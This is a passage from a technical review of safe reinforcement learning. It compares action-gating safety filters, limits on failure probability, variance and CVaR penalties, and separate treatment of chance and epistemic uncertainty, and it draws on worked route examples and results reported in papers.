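Much recent work uses an estimate of failure risk to change or block individual actions while the agent is acting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) applies this approach to dead ends in online learning. The method first trains a recovery policy solely to avoid violations. When the agent proposes an action, the method estimates what would happen if the recovery policy took over afterwards. It intervenes only if the action would lead to a dead end, so the agent can still take risks from which it can escape.

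*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a budget $d$ for the discounted cost of an episode. The agent follows its learned policy only while

$$\text{cost so far} + \gamma^t \times \text{pessimistic forecast of the remaining cost} < d,$$

where the forecast assumes that a cautious fallback policy takes over after the proposed action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over at once. The paper proves that with high probability every training episode stays within the budget, provided that the learned model states its own uncertainty correctly.

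Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, predict from recent observations the risk $\hat\rho(a)$ that each available action will soon cause a violation. They use the prediction in three ways. The agent subtracts a multiple of it from the reward during training, and when choosing an action it rejects any whose predicted risk is above a threshold. It ranks the remaining actions by

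$$Q_{\text{gate}}(a) = \big(1-\hat\rho(a)\big)\,Q^+(a) + \hat\rho(a)\,Q^-(a),$$

where $Q^+$ and $Q^-$ are the highest and lowest estimates from an ensemble of value functions. This formula makes the agent cautious only where the ensemble disagrees. If every member gives the short route a value of 9.09, its score is 9.09 whatever the predicted risk, so a danger that the agent knows well has to be caught by the penalty or the threshold.

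Besides simulated glucose control, Liu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated navigation tasks. On the first, its average cost for unsafe behaviour was 37, compared with 110 for PPO, a standard algorithm without safety constraints, but its average reward was 5.4, compared with 11.4 for PPO. Two constrained methods had even lower costs, but their rewards were negative. On the second task, the method's cost was 106, compared with 278 for PPO, and five constrained methods had lower costs but also lower rewards. Costs of this size build up over many unsafe steps, so the results provide little evidence about a failure that ends the episode.

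All such filters need a rule for when no action is acceptable. Liu and colleagues choose the action with the lowest predicted risk, and *FAITH* (2026) likewise prioritizes lower harm when it cannot meet its safety condition. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) tries to act earlier, predicting whether the system will stay safe over the next several steps and changing the proposed action as little as possible.

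A system that runs indefinitely poses a harder problem. If every step carries some fixed chance of failure, however small, the system will certainly fail one day, and no policy meets a limit on the probability of ever failing. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, maximise the long-run survival rate instead:

$$\lambda = \lim_{n \to \infty} \tfrac{1}{n} \log P(\text{no unsafe state in } n \text{ steps}).$$

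An emergency controller pursues this goal against the worst action the regular controller could take, while the regular controller minimises the average cost of the task. In a 5 by 5 grid with three unsafe cells, the learned policies had a violation probability of exactly zero over 100 training runs. But the emergency controller had a shield mode that blocks every move into an unsafe cell, so it only had to learn to switch the shield on. The safety proof likewise assumes that some emergency policy is safe whatever the regular controller does, and it covers only the policy that learning converges to, not the exploration before that.

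### Predicted and actual probabilities

A limit of 0.05 on the probability of failure means little if the agent's estimates are not probabilities. *EigenSafe* (2025) points out that many learned safety critics, the networks that score how safe a state or action is, produce scores with no fixed relation to the chance of staying safe. These scores can still be useful for ranking states by danger. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026), the tenth of states that a critic scored as most dangerous had 6.88 times the overall rate of collisions in the following two seconds. Such a ranking is enough to direct training towards difficult situations, but a designer can't use it to determine which score corresponds to a 5 per cent risk.

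*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) found that uncorrected predictors for camera-controlled vehicles and a cart pole were commonly overconfident, and that recalibrating them against observed outcomes consistently reduced the error. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows that two models can need very different thresholds to reach the same error rate. In one experiment, a robot tilted a filled bottle and a filter had to stop it before it spilled. The researchers set the filter's threshold so that it would wrongly accept about 12 per cent of the runs that end in a spill. This meant rejecting any action with a predicted failure probability above 0.02 for a model that used only camera images, and above 0.24 for a model with additional sensors. Both filters then performed close to the target.

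This kind of correction requires examples of failure. The robot controller in *SEVI* (2026), for instance, uses thresholds set from 50 successful and 50 failed runs. Developers of self-driving cars cannot collect 50 fatal crashes to set a threshold, and one set in a simulator may not work on the road.

### What a limit ignores

Even with perfect estimates, a limit makes no distinction between risks below it. With $\omega = 0.10$, both routes are acceptable, and the agent takes the short one. It fails nine times as often as it would on the other route, for an extra return of 1.17. A slightly lower limit would have ruled out the short route whatever its reward. Few people are indifferent to risk up to a certain point and then unwilling to accept any more for any reward. A designer can soften the effect by keeping a failure penalty as well, but must then still choose the size of that penalty.

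At $\omega = 0.005$, neither route is acceptable and the vehicle has to stay where it is. This may be the right answer for a delivery, but for a critically ill patient, doing nothing may be the most dangerous treatment a doctor can choose. Where staying put is safe, a limit on the probability of failure can encourage idleness. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* reports that competing methods often kept their costs low by remaining in safe regions and never completing the task.

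The limit also needs a definition that covers cases where the failure probability is itself uncertain. For the short route, with one failure in 20 runs, the posterior gives about a 72 per cent chance that the true failure probability exceeds 0.05. At $\omega = 0.10$, the posterior mean of 0.091 is within the limit, but the true value still has a 36 per cent chance of exceeding it. For 95 per cent confidence that the true value is within the limit, $\omega$ would have to be at least 0.207.

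Strict limits therefore need a lot of data. With a uniform prior, 58 runs without a failure are enough to be 95 per cent sure that a route's failure probability is below 0.05. A limit of 0.01 takes 298 failure-free runs, and a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

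## Does return variance measure the danger of failure?

Researchers who penalise return variance and researchers who limit the probability of failure define "risk" differently. For the first group, a policy is risky if its return varies a lot between episodes. Geibel and Wysotzki instead define risk as the probability of failure, and García and Fernández (2012) start from the same definition in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*. A policy can be risky in one sense and safe in the other, so a variance penalty protects against failure only in problems where policies with lower return variance also fail less often.

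### A return of one or zero

Suppose a patient's survival gives a return of 1 and death gives 0, and let $p$ be the probability of survival. The mean return is $p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so the mean-variance score is

$$S(p) = p - \lambda\,p(1-p) = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda p^2 .$$

The slope of this score is $1 - \lambda + 2\lambda p$. If $\lambda$ is at most 1, the slope is positive for every $p$ above 0, and the score ranks policies exactly as survival does. The variance penalty then does no harm, but it does no good either. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the slope is negative wherever

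$$p < \frac{\lambda - 1}{2\lambda},$$

and in that range a policy with lower survival gets a higher score. With $\lambda = 2$, for example, a treatment that saves 10 per cent of patients scores $-0.08$ and one that saves 20 per cent scores $-0.12$. Saving a few more patients makes the outcome less predictable, because the variance of a two-valued outcome rises until $p$ reaches one half.

The boundary never exceeds one half, so the score still ranks policies correctly among those that save most patients. But it ranks certain death above every policy with $p$ between 0 and $1 - 1/\lambda$, because $S(p)$ is negative in that range, while certain death has zero mean and zero variance and so scores 0.

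| $\lambda$ | Score falls as survival rises, up to | Certain death scores higher than any survival rate between 0 and |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.99 |

At $\lambda = 100$, a treatment that kills everyone scores higher than one that saves 98 per cent. A defender of variance can fairly reply that nobody would use such a weight here, because maximising the mean already maximises survival. The penalty has a purpose only when the policies also differ in rewards other than survival.

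### Certain failure in the two-route example

A third route on which the vehicle always fails would have a mean and variance of 0, so it would score 0 at every $\lambda$. The short route's score falls below 0 at $\lambda = 1.1$ and the long route's at $\lambda = 12.5$, so the agent would choose certain failure at any $\lambda$ above 12.5. In general, if a route earns $c$ on success and 0 on failure, and fails with probability $q$, its mean divided by its variance is $1/(cq)$. Certain failure scores higher than that route whenever $\lambda$ exceeds this ratio.

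The agent takes the long route only if the operator sets a weight from 0.15 to 12.5, and this range depends on the units of reward. Switching from dollars to cents lowers the upper limit to 0.125, so if the operator keeps a weight of 0.2, the agent takes the route that always fails.

Adding a failure penalty makes this problem worse. The returns from success and failure affect variance only through the gap $D$ between them, and certain failure scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds $1/(Dq)$. With a penalty of 990, the gap on the long route grows from 8 to 998, and the limit on $\lambda$ drops from 12.5 to 0.10. A designer who combines a failure penalty with a variance weight $\lambda$ must therefore lower $\lambda$ as the penalty increases.

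Counting only the returns below the mean, which gives the semi-variance, hardly helps. It moves the long route's limit from 12.5 to 12.6, because failures already account for nearly all of that route's variance. Taking the square root of the semi-variance helps much more. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, compare nine measures of spread and cite a proof by Tamar and colleagues that this one, the semi-deviation, combines with the mean into a coherent risk measure, which is always monotone. For a return of $c$ or 0, the mean minus $\lambda$ semi-deviations is

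$$c\,(1-q)\,\big(1 - \lambda\sqrt{q}\big).$$

If $\lambda$ is at most 1, this can't fall below 0, and it ranks routes in the same order in any currency. The operator takes the long route at any weight between 0.60 and 1.

The monotone version of the mean-variance score, described earlier, also removes the preference for certain failure. At $\lambda = 20$ it gives the long route 1.24, the short route 0.13 and certain failure 0. However, some odd behaviour remained when Cacciamani and colleagues tried it on their grid. With moderately small penalties the agent made two unnecessary moves before finishing, and with moderately large ones it made a pointless round trip.

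### The tank experiment

Geibel and Wysotzki tested the difference between variance and failure on a chemical engineering control problem. A tank feeds a distillation column, which works best when the tank's outflow is 0.8. The inflow is random. At each of 16 steps, the agent sets the outflow to one of 21 values between 0.55 and 1.05, and the tank level changes by one-tenth of the difference between inflow and outflow. The level starts at 0.4, and the episode ends in failure if it leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75.

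The reward at each step is the negative squared difference between the outflow and 0.8, so the tank level does not affect it. The average inflow starts at 1.8, falls to 0.2 and then rises to 1.2. To keep the level safe, the agent often has to move the outflow away from 0.8, which lowers its reward.

Li and colleagues had solved this problem in 2002 with an optimiser that assumes linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows. It produces a fixed schedule of outflows. Geibel and Wysotzki applied two versions of their algorithm, which searches for the largest weight on reward that keeps failure within a limit. The first version uses the current tank level as input, while the second uses only the time and past outflows, so it also produces a fixed schedule. They trained each version ten times and tested every policy on 1,000 runs. The table gives the total squared deviation from 0.8, where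 lower is better, at two required probabilities of keeping the level in range throughout.

| Method | 80% reliability | 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' optimiser | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learner that sees the tank level | 0.00758 | 0.0200 |
| Learner with a fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The learner that observes the level did best at both settings, but it used information that the optimiser's schedule could not. Of the two fixed schedules, the learned one did better at 80 per cent and worse at 90. The learner's main advantage is that it needs neither of the optimiser's assumptions. In a harder version of the problem, the concentrations of two substances also had to stay in range, the dynamics were nonlinear, and the inflow had one of two typical compositions, drawn at random for each run. The learner's lowest failure probability there was 0.062, so it could not have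 met a 5 per cent limit.

For comparison, Geibel and Wysotzki ran a learner by Neuneier and Mihatsch that treats risk as variability of the return. Its risk setting ranges from risk-seeking through neutral to an extreme where only the worst outcome counts. On the tank task, the learner found the same policy whatever the setting, which was to keep the outflow at 0.8. This policy gives the highest possible return, exactly 0, on every run, so its variance is zero.

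This policy has no return variance, but with the inflow figures from the experiment it fails in more than 40 per cent of runs by breaking the limits on the level. The level after four steps averages 0.74 with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so it is above 0.75 in about 30 per cent of runs. In about another 13 per cent, it is below 0.25 after 14 steps.

Geibel and Wysotzki rightly conclude that variance-based methods are unsuited to this problem, but the difficulty in their experiment affects every criterion based only on the return, because none can respond to a danger that the reward leaves out. An agent that maximised expected return, CVaR or entropic risk would also keep the outflow at 0.8, since that policy earns the highest possible return with certainty. Their grid world is better evidence against variance itself, because an agent that failed there missed the reward for reaching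 a goal. Even so, they found that heading for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than heading for the goals as fast as possible.

### When failure costs return

The case for using variance is strongest when failure is rare and lowers the return a lot. If failure lowers the return by $D$ and has a small probability $q$, the return variance is $D^2 q(1-q)$, or roughly $D^2 q$. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the variance is then almost the same as adding a penalty of $\lambda D^2$ to each failure. On the long route, $\lambda = 0.15$ works like an extra penalty of about 9.6 per failure.

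*Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues, 2021) shows that such a penalty can reduce failures in practice. Successor features are predictions of how much of certain quantities, such as closeness to a target, a policy will accumulate. Multiplying them by the reward weights of a new task gives the policy's value in that task without retraining. The method also predicts how much these totals vary, so the agent can estimate the return variance in a new task and subtract a multiple of it from the estimated value when choosing actions.

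In the Reacher task, a simulated arm with two joints moves its tip to a target. The agent trained on four targets and was then tested on eight others. Two training targets and four test targets were each at the centre of a hazardous circle of radius 0.06. Each step inside a circle had a 0.035 probability of causing a breakdown, which carried a penalty of 3. The reward per step was 1 minus four times the distance to the target.

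Holding the tip on a hazardous target instead of at the edge of the circle earns 0.24 more per step for closeness but loses 0.105 per step to breakdowns, so a risk-neutral agent stays on the target. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.9, staying there adds 1.35 to the expected return and 1.60 to the variance. If the arm could hold perfectly still, an agent with a variance weight above about 0.84 should therefore move the tip to the edge.

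The trained agent behaved much like this. Across ten training runs, as the penalty setting rose from 0 to 4, breakdowns on the test targets fell steadily and return fell gradually. The arm learned to hover at the boundary of the hazardous circles. A similar agent without successor features had slightly fewer breakdowns at most of the same settings, but it often failed to find the test targets, and this also keeps an arm out of the circles.

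In Reacher, the episode continues after a breakdown, so a breakdown is not a failure state. Breakdowns are not very rare either. An arm held on a hazardous target for a full 500-step episode would break down 17 or 18 times on average, so the agent had plenty of examples to learn from.

Gimelfarb and colleagues' other test includes something closer to a true failure. An agent collects objects in a grid of four rooms, where some cells are traps. Each step in a trap has a 5 per cent chance of ending the episode with a penalty of 2. Over a series of 128 tasks in which the objects' values changed, failures per task gradually decreased with the variance penalty and increased slightly without it. Raising the penalty setting from 0 to 4 reduced the total reward by about a quarter. The agent could earn rewards without entering a trap. This matters because $\lambda$ has no upper limit for a policy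 that never fails, and certain failure becomes attractive only when every good policy carries some risk.

### Where variance is a usable proxy

Variance can thus serve as a proxy for the danger of failure when failure lowers the return and $\lambda$ stays well below $1/(Dq)$ for the policies worth choosing. Failures must also cause most of the variance. Suppose fuel costs on the long route vary from trip to trip, with a standard deviation of 3 and the same average as before. This adds 9 to the route's variance, raising it to 9.63, above the short route's 8.26. The short route now has the higher mean and the lower variance, so the agent takes it at every $\lambda$, although it is nine times as likely to fail.

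*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a related example with two policies, only one of which exposes the agent to noise that can produce arbitrarily large losses. If the noise is small enough, that policy has the lower variance. For example, the first policy's return might be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the second's is $+2$ or $-2$ with equal probability. Their variances are 1 and 4. If any return below $-3$ means ruin, the first policy leads to ruin in about one in 740 episodes and the second never does.

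A designer who chooses a variance penalty to minimize the spread of returns can miss the setting that gives the highest returns in the worst episodes. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* reports results for an agent trained on a simulated production line for superconducting wire. A penalty of 0.01 cut the standard deviation of the return from 6.78 to 2.52 and raised the average return in the worst tenth of episodes from 50.77 to 52.55. At a penalty of 1, the standard deviation rose to 4.16, which the paper treats as a sign of too much caution. But the worst tenth then averaged 53.43, the highest of any setting, and the mean return was also higher than at 0.01.

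Even where variance is the right target, an agent may fail to learn from it. In tests on a maze, a moon landing and two simulated robots, Luo and colleagues found that penalties on variance and semi-variance often produced neither a cautious policy nor a good risk-neutral one, because squaring the returns makes the gradient estimates very noisy. With four other measures, including the Gini deviation and the semi-deviation, the agent in the moon landing test landed on the less noisy side more than 80 per cent of the time. Gimelfarb and colleagues had similar trouble estimating variance with neural networks, and in Reacher they first learned the feature distributions, then computed the variances from them.

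A designer who can list the failure states has little reason to accept these conditions, because an agent can learn the failure probability from the same episodes as the variance. The variance penalty is more useful when nobody has labelled the danger and its only sign is erratic rewards. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* includes such a test on a grid with a frozen zone where rewards are very noisy. A penalty of 0.1 reduced the return variance from about 3,000 to about 500 with little change in the mean. In a companion test, the penalised agents learned to walk around the zone.

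## Should chance and lack of knowledge be penalised together or apart?

Return variance and the CVaR of the return reflect both chance and lack of knowledge, whereas a percentile or CVaR over models reflects only lack of knowledge. A designer who worries about both must decide whether one penalty is enough or each needs its own weight.

### The case for one penalty

A crash harms a passenger just as much whether or not the operator knew the odds. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an automated taxi. The direct route through the city centre has the shortest expected journey time, but occasionally takes extremely long when heavy traffic coincides with a run of red lights. The taxi doesn't know the day's traffic at first but learns about it by driving, whereas the lights remain a matter of chance. Penalising only one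 of these two sources of risk would understate the risk of very long journeys that result from both together.

Their method plans in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, whose state includes the history of everything the agent has seen. The history determines the posterior over dynamics, and the transition probabilities are averages over this posterior, so they change as the history grows. In the casino example, the agent would thus learn from a single loss that the machine never pays. The return in this enlarged MDP varies because of both chance and lack of knowledge, and the agent maximises the return's CVaR.

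Rigter and colleagues show what this means with the dual form of CVaR, in which an imaginary adversary makes bad outcomes more likely. The adversary may now multiply the prior probability of each model $M$ by $\delta(M)$ and the transition probabilities within that model by $\xi_M$. For a fixed policy,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_{\delta,\,\xi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta,\xi}[G] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta(M)\prod_t \xi_M(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha}$$

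for every model and every path, where the altered probabilities must still add up to one. The adversary therefore has one budget for both kinds of uncertainty. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the budget is a factor of 5, so if the adversary doubles the probability of a model, it can make a path within that model at most 2.5 times as likely.

On the short route, this budget raises the failure probability from 1/11 to 5/11, which gives a CVaR of 5.45. If the only danger is a bridge that may already have collapsed, the adversary applies the whole factor to the prior. If the operator has 2,198 recorded runs, the adversary applies nearly all of it to the transitions. The CVaR is 5.45 either way. A supporter of one penalty considers this correct, because someone about to make a single trip faces the same chance of failure in both cases.

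### Searching for a cautious plan

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task, so a planner cannot list them all. Rigter and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the agent and an adversary. The agent chooses an action, the adversary chooses how to alter the transition probabilities within its remaining budget, and the next state is drawn from the altered probabilities. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many such games from the current state and concentrates on the most promising branches. It favours options with high estimated values when choosing for the agent and low ones when choosing for the adversary, with a bonus for options it has rarely tried.

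The adversary can choose from a continuous range of alterations, so the search begins with a few and adds more as it revisits a position. It chooses each new alteration using a statistical model of the values found so far. It runs 100,000 simulations before the first move and 25,000 before each later one.

The remaining budget is the running risk level of Chow and colleagues. Hau and colleagues refuted the claim that Chow's method is optimal, and they note that the 2021 work extended it to the Bayesian case without proof. The formula above still holds for any fixed policy, but solving the game may overstate the achievable CVaR and may not give the best policy. The experimental results are less affected because they are measured returns.

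In one experiment, a gambler starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. The chance of winning is unknown, with a Beta(10/11, 1/11) prior whose mean is 10/11. In the other, a car crosses a road network with four types of road, and the distribution of travel times on each type is unknown. The table gives the CVaR over 2,000 episodes. The cautious methods in each column optimise CVaR at the level shown for that column.

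| Method | Betting, 3% | Betting, 20% | Driving, 3% | Driving, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search with adversary | 9.98 | 20.09 | 23.51 | 27.76 |
| Value iteration with full history | 10.00 | 20.77 | not run | not run |
| Policy gradient | 2.90 | 19.85 | 23.92 | 24.70 |
| CVaR planning in the averaged model | 0.00 | 19.33 | 20.65 | 20.42 |
| Risk-neutral tree search | 0.00 | 17.07 | 5.56 | 21.46 |

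A gambler with no money cannot bet again, so going broke is a kind of failure state. At the 3 per cent level, the tree search learned to bet almost nothing, while the planner that used the averaged model went broke in at least 3 per cent of episodes. Lack of knowledge is dangerous here because it makes bad outcomes occur together. In the averaged model, rounds are independent, so the probability of six losses in a row is about one in 1.8 million. Under the actual prior, the first loss raises the chance of another from 9 to 55 per cent, and the probability of six in a row is 1.9 per cent.

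At the 20 per cent level in the betting game, the cautious methods differ by little more than their standard errors of about 1. On the roads, the tree search had a clear advantage at 20 per cent, but the policy gradient did slightly better at 3 per cent. Caution lowered the average return on the roads from 50.2 for the risk-neutral search to 38.3 for the cautious search at the 20 per cent level. The true model in every episode came from the planner's prior, so the tests do not show what happens when the prior is wrong.

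In the betting game at the 3 per cent level, the tree search took about 18 seconds per episode. Value iteration took 8,620 seconds but had to run only once, so it would take less total time after about 480 episodes. However, value iteration does not scale to larger problems, and the tree search can handle only simple priors because it must compute a posterior at every position.

### One risk measure for recorded data

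An offline agent cannot update its beliefs by acting. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, present a method for this setting called 1R2R. Earlier risk-averse offline methods used one technique to keep the agent close to the data and another to make it cautious about chance. 1R2R uses a single risk measure for both:

1. Train an ensemble of networks on the recorded data. Each network predicts a normal distribution over next states and rewards.
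2. Start a short simulated run from a recorded state and choose an action with the current policy.
3. Draw several candidate next states from the ensemble as a whole. The candidates are spread out if the dynamics are noisy or if the networks disagree.
4. Rank the candidates by their estimated values and pick one at random from the worst fraction $\alpha$.
5. Add the transition to a synthetic dataset, and repeat from step 2 for the rest of the run.
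6. Update the policy and the value estimates with an ordinary learning algorithm on a mixture of real and synthetic data, then simulate more runs.

Because the method selects bad outcomes at every step, it optimises a dynamic risk. Suppose that chance gives the next state a standard deviation of $\sigma_A$, that the networks' means have a standard deviation of $\sigma_E$, and that the value changes by $K$ for each unit of change in the state. If everything is normally distributed, the CVaR at 10 per cent is

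$$V - 1.755\,|K|\,\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2},$$

where $V$ is the value at the mean next state. Either kind of uncertainty lowers the score, but their effects do not simply add up. With $K = 1$, a disagreement of $\sigma_E = 1$ costs 1.755 where the dynamics are deterministic. Where chance already gives a standard deviation of 4, the same disagreement costs only 0.22 more. An agent with one penalty thus pays little attention to its own ignorance in noisy surroundings.

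Rigter and colleagues tested 1R2R on simulated HIV treatment, where the agent sets the doses of two drugs whose efficacy varies at random, and on a currency task, where it must exchange 100 units at a fluctuating rate before a deadline. They compared it with CODAC, a risk-sensitive offline method, and RAMBO, a risk-neutral one that trains against pessimistic models. They also removed parts of 1R2R to see what each contributed.

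| Method | HIV, CVaR at 10% | HIV, mean | Currency, CVaR at 10% | Currency, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 53.9 | 73.5 | 64.0 | 78.8 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 47.3 | 64.3 | 61.3 | 80.1 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 41.2 | 56.7 | 31.4 | 99.7 |
| CODAC | 26.7 | 59.9 | 67.6 | 74.0 |
| RAMBO | 52.5 | 73.3 | 28.7 | 99.6 |

On HIV treatment, 1R2R scored twice as high as CODAC but hardly higher than RAMBO, which is not designed to avoid bad luck. The task apparently leaves little room to trade average health for safety. The currency task does allow trading average returns for safety, and on it CODAC did slightly better than 1R2R, while RAMBO did badly.

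Removing parts of the method gives only weak support for penalising both kinds of uncertainty in these two tasks. A single model has no disagreement to penalise, yet using one lowered the score by less than 3 points on the currency task. The score fell by 6.6 on HIV treatment, but the single-model results had a standard deviation of 12.4 between training runs. Stronger evidence comes from robot tasks with deterministic dynamics, where training with a single model failed on some datasets. On one dataset for a hopping robot, the single-model version scored 45.8 on average, compared with 81.6 for the full method.

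Rigter and colleagues also added random pushes to two simulated robots whose episodes end when they fall, which is the closest of their tests to a failure state. The recommended version of 1R2R had the highest CVaR on three of the 12 datasets. On data that mixed medium and expert behaviour from a walking robot under strong pushes, it scored 10.8, while a risk-neutral method that imitates the data scored 60.2.

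The researchers trained 1R2R for dynamic risk but measured static CVaR because they found it unclear how to evaluate dynamic risk. Like Ni and colleagues, they chose the settings of all methods by running policies in the true environment. They suggest that future work adjust the aversion to chance and to lack of knowledge separately, since this might matter when the estimates of either are poor.

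### A thousand trips with the same unknown

The argument for one penalty is strongest for a single trip. An operator who sends out 1,000 vehicles is in a different position, because all the trips share the same unknown failure probability $\theta$. Good and bad luck largely cancel out over so many trips, but an error in the estimate of $\theta$ affects every one of them. The average return $\bar G$ over $n$ trips has variance

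$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar G) = 100\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta) + \frac{100\,\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]}{n} .$$

With one failure in 20 recorded runs and $n = 1{,}000$, this is $0.359 + 0.008 = 0.367$. Lack of knowledge accounts for 98 per cent of the total, compared with 4 per cent for a single trip. For any Beta posterior, the two parts are equal when $n$ is the sum of the two parameters. With a uniform prior, that sum is the number of recorded runs plus two, so after 20 recorded runs, lack of knowledge is the larger part if the operator plans more than 22 trips.

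Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives the same reason for using robust MDPs, which ignore chance within each model. If the policy runs many times, the fluctuation between runs averages out. The low variance of the average return lets the operator predict the losses well, but it does not make any trip safer for the people on board. The operator still expects about 91 failed trips in 1,000.

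A planner that draws a new model for each trip would miss the error that the trips share. It would treat the 1,000 trips as independent and estimate the variance of their average at 0.008, which is 44 times too small. 1R2R draws a new model from the ensemble at every step, so it also treats a lasting error within an episode as a series of independent chance events. It partly compensates by assuming a bad outcome at each step.

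More data can remove lack of knowledge but not chance, so the operator should respond to them differently. Suppose each failure carries a penalty of 10. The short route is then better than the long one if $\theta$ is below 0.109. An operator who had to choose now would take the short route, since the mean of $\theta$ is 0.091. If the operator could learn $\theta$ first, they would switch to the long route whenever $\theta$ was above 0.109. The last column of the table gives the expected gain per trip from learning $\theta$. The variances exclude the penalty.

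| Evidence on the short route | Variance, one trip | Variance, average of 1,000 trips | Gain from learning $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 failures in 2,198 runs | 8.26 | 0.012 | under 0.001 |
| 1 failure in 20 runs | 8.26 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| No failure in 9 runs | 8.26 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| A bridge that may have collapsed | 8.26 | 8.26 | 1.62 |

With the long record, the operator has nothing useful left to learn and can only accept the danger or take the other route. The short route's expected score is 0.36 higher than the long route's, and sending someone to look at the bridge is worth more than that. A single penalty on the variance of one trip is the same in all four cases, so the operator cannot use it to decide when to investigate. The same reasoning applies when an agent can hand a decision to a person. Valdettaro and Faisal cite a 2021 method by Joshi and colleagues that estimates both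 uncertainties to decide when to defer treatment.

An agent that plans in a Bayes-adaptive MDP can work this out without a second penalty if inspection is one of its actions, because its plan includes what it would do after each possible result. The case for two penalties therefore applies mainly to simpler agents, which score actions without planning for what they might learn. Most agents based on neural networks are of this kind.

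### Separate estimates, separate weights

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two with a pair of networks. Each predicts $N$ quantiles of the return for every action, and the training procedure makes the pair approximate two draws from the posterior. Let $y_i^A$ and $y_i^B$ be their predictions of quantile $i$. The estimates are

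$$\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N \big(y_i^A - y_i^B\big)^2, \qquad \tilde\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Cov}_i\big(y_i^A,\, y_i^B\big).$$

The covariance between the two networks' quantiles measures only the spread they share. Suppose one network puts three quantiles at 0, 6 and 12, and the other puts them at 4, 6 and 8. The average variance within a network is 13.3, which might look like the effect of chance. The covariance is 8, and the other 5.3 comes from the difference between the networks.

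For each action, the agent subtracts $\lambda\tilde\sigma_{\text{aleatoric}}$ from the action's mean return, then draws a random score centred on the result, with variance proportional to $\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}}$. It takes the action with the highest score. This penalises actions for chance but encourages the agent to try those it knows little about.

Clements and colleagues tested this on a grid of ten cells beside a cliff. A path along the ledge has an expected return of 4.8, but on each windy cell the agent has a 5 per cent chance of falling, which restarts the task. A longer path always returns 4. Over 30 training runs, the agent with separate estimates had the fewest falls. An otherwise identical agent that measured chance by the variance within one network took longer to find the safe path and fell more often. It probably treated its inexperience of the safe path as danger,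 an error that a combined penalty can cause.

However, the agent learned about the ledge partly by falling off it. If the first fall were final, a designer would want the agent to respond to lack of knowledge in the opposite way. Separating the estimates does not determine which response is right. The agent should avoid unfamiliar actions where trials are forbidden, and ask a competent person where it can. The method also measures disagreement about a one-step target instead of the whole return, so it can miss uncertainty about what happens later in the episode.

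*DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets the agent adjust its caution about lack of knowledge as it learns. The agent evaluates each action by a CVaR over the value estimates of an ensemble, with a risk level that can differ between states and actions. It favours the level at which this CVaR has changed least during training. In the experiments, the agent was neutral towards chance.

In a simulated drone task with dense obstacles, this agent reached its target on 64 per cent of 500 test flights, compared with 60 per cent for the next best method. But it also collided slightly more often, on 28 per cent of flights compared with 26. With half as many obstacles, it collided on 13 per cent of flights and the other method on 5. The adjustable risk level made the agent learn faster and score higher, but it did not reduce collisions.

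### Telling them apart when failures are rare

Separate weights are useful only if an agent can measure each kind of uncertainty. If the short route's true failure probability is 0.05, the operator has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no failure in 20 runs. Two networks trained on a record with no failures may agree that the route is safe, in which case both their covariance and their disagreement are zero. A uniform prior would still give an aleatoric part of 4.15 and an epistemic part of 0.19, but the risk in these figures comes from the prior, since the record contains no failures.

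Valdettaro and Faisal found this kind of false confidence in an ensemble of networks that each learned a return distribution, a method that Festor and colleagues proposed in 2021. They estimated a gridworld model from observed transition frequencies and trained the ensemble on experience simulated from it. The disagreement became small in every visited state, however little data went into the model. The smallest dataset had 25 transitions, fewer than the 80 that the gridworld allows. The networks had unlimited experience of one estimated model, so their disagreement reflected only how far training had progressed. An ensemble whose members learn from different plausible models would avoid this fault.

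Ensembles have had mixed results in tests on ordinary prediction tasks. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reported the most favourable result, a correlation of about 0.95 between an ensemble's disagreement and the uncertainty due to random differences in training. These differences contributed more uncertainty than the choice of data sample did. For rare failures, the choice of sample may well contribute more, because much depends on whether the sample happens to include a failure, and disagreement among networks trained on the same sample does not reflect what another sample would have contained.

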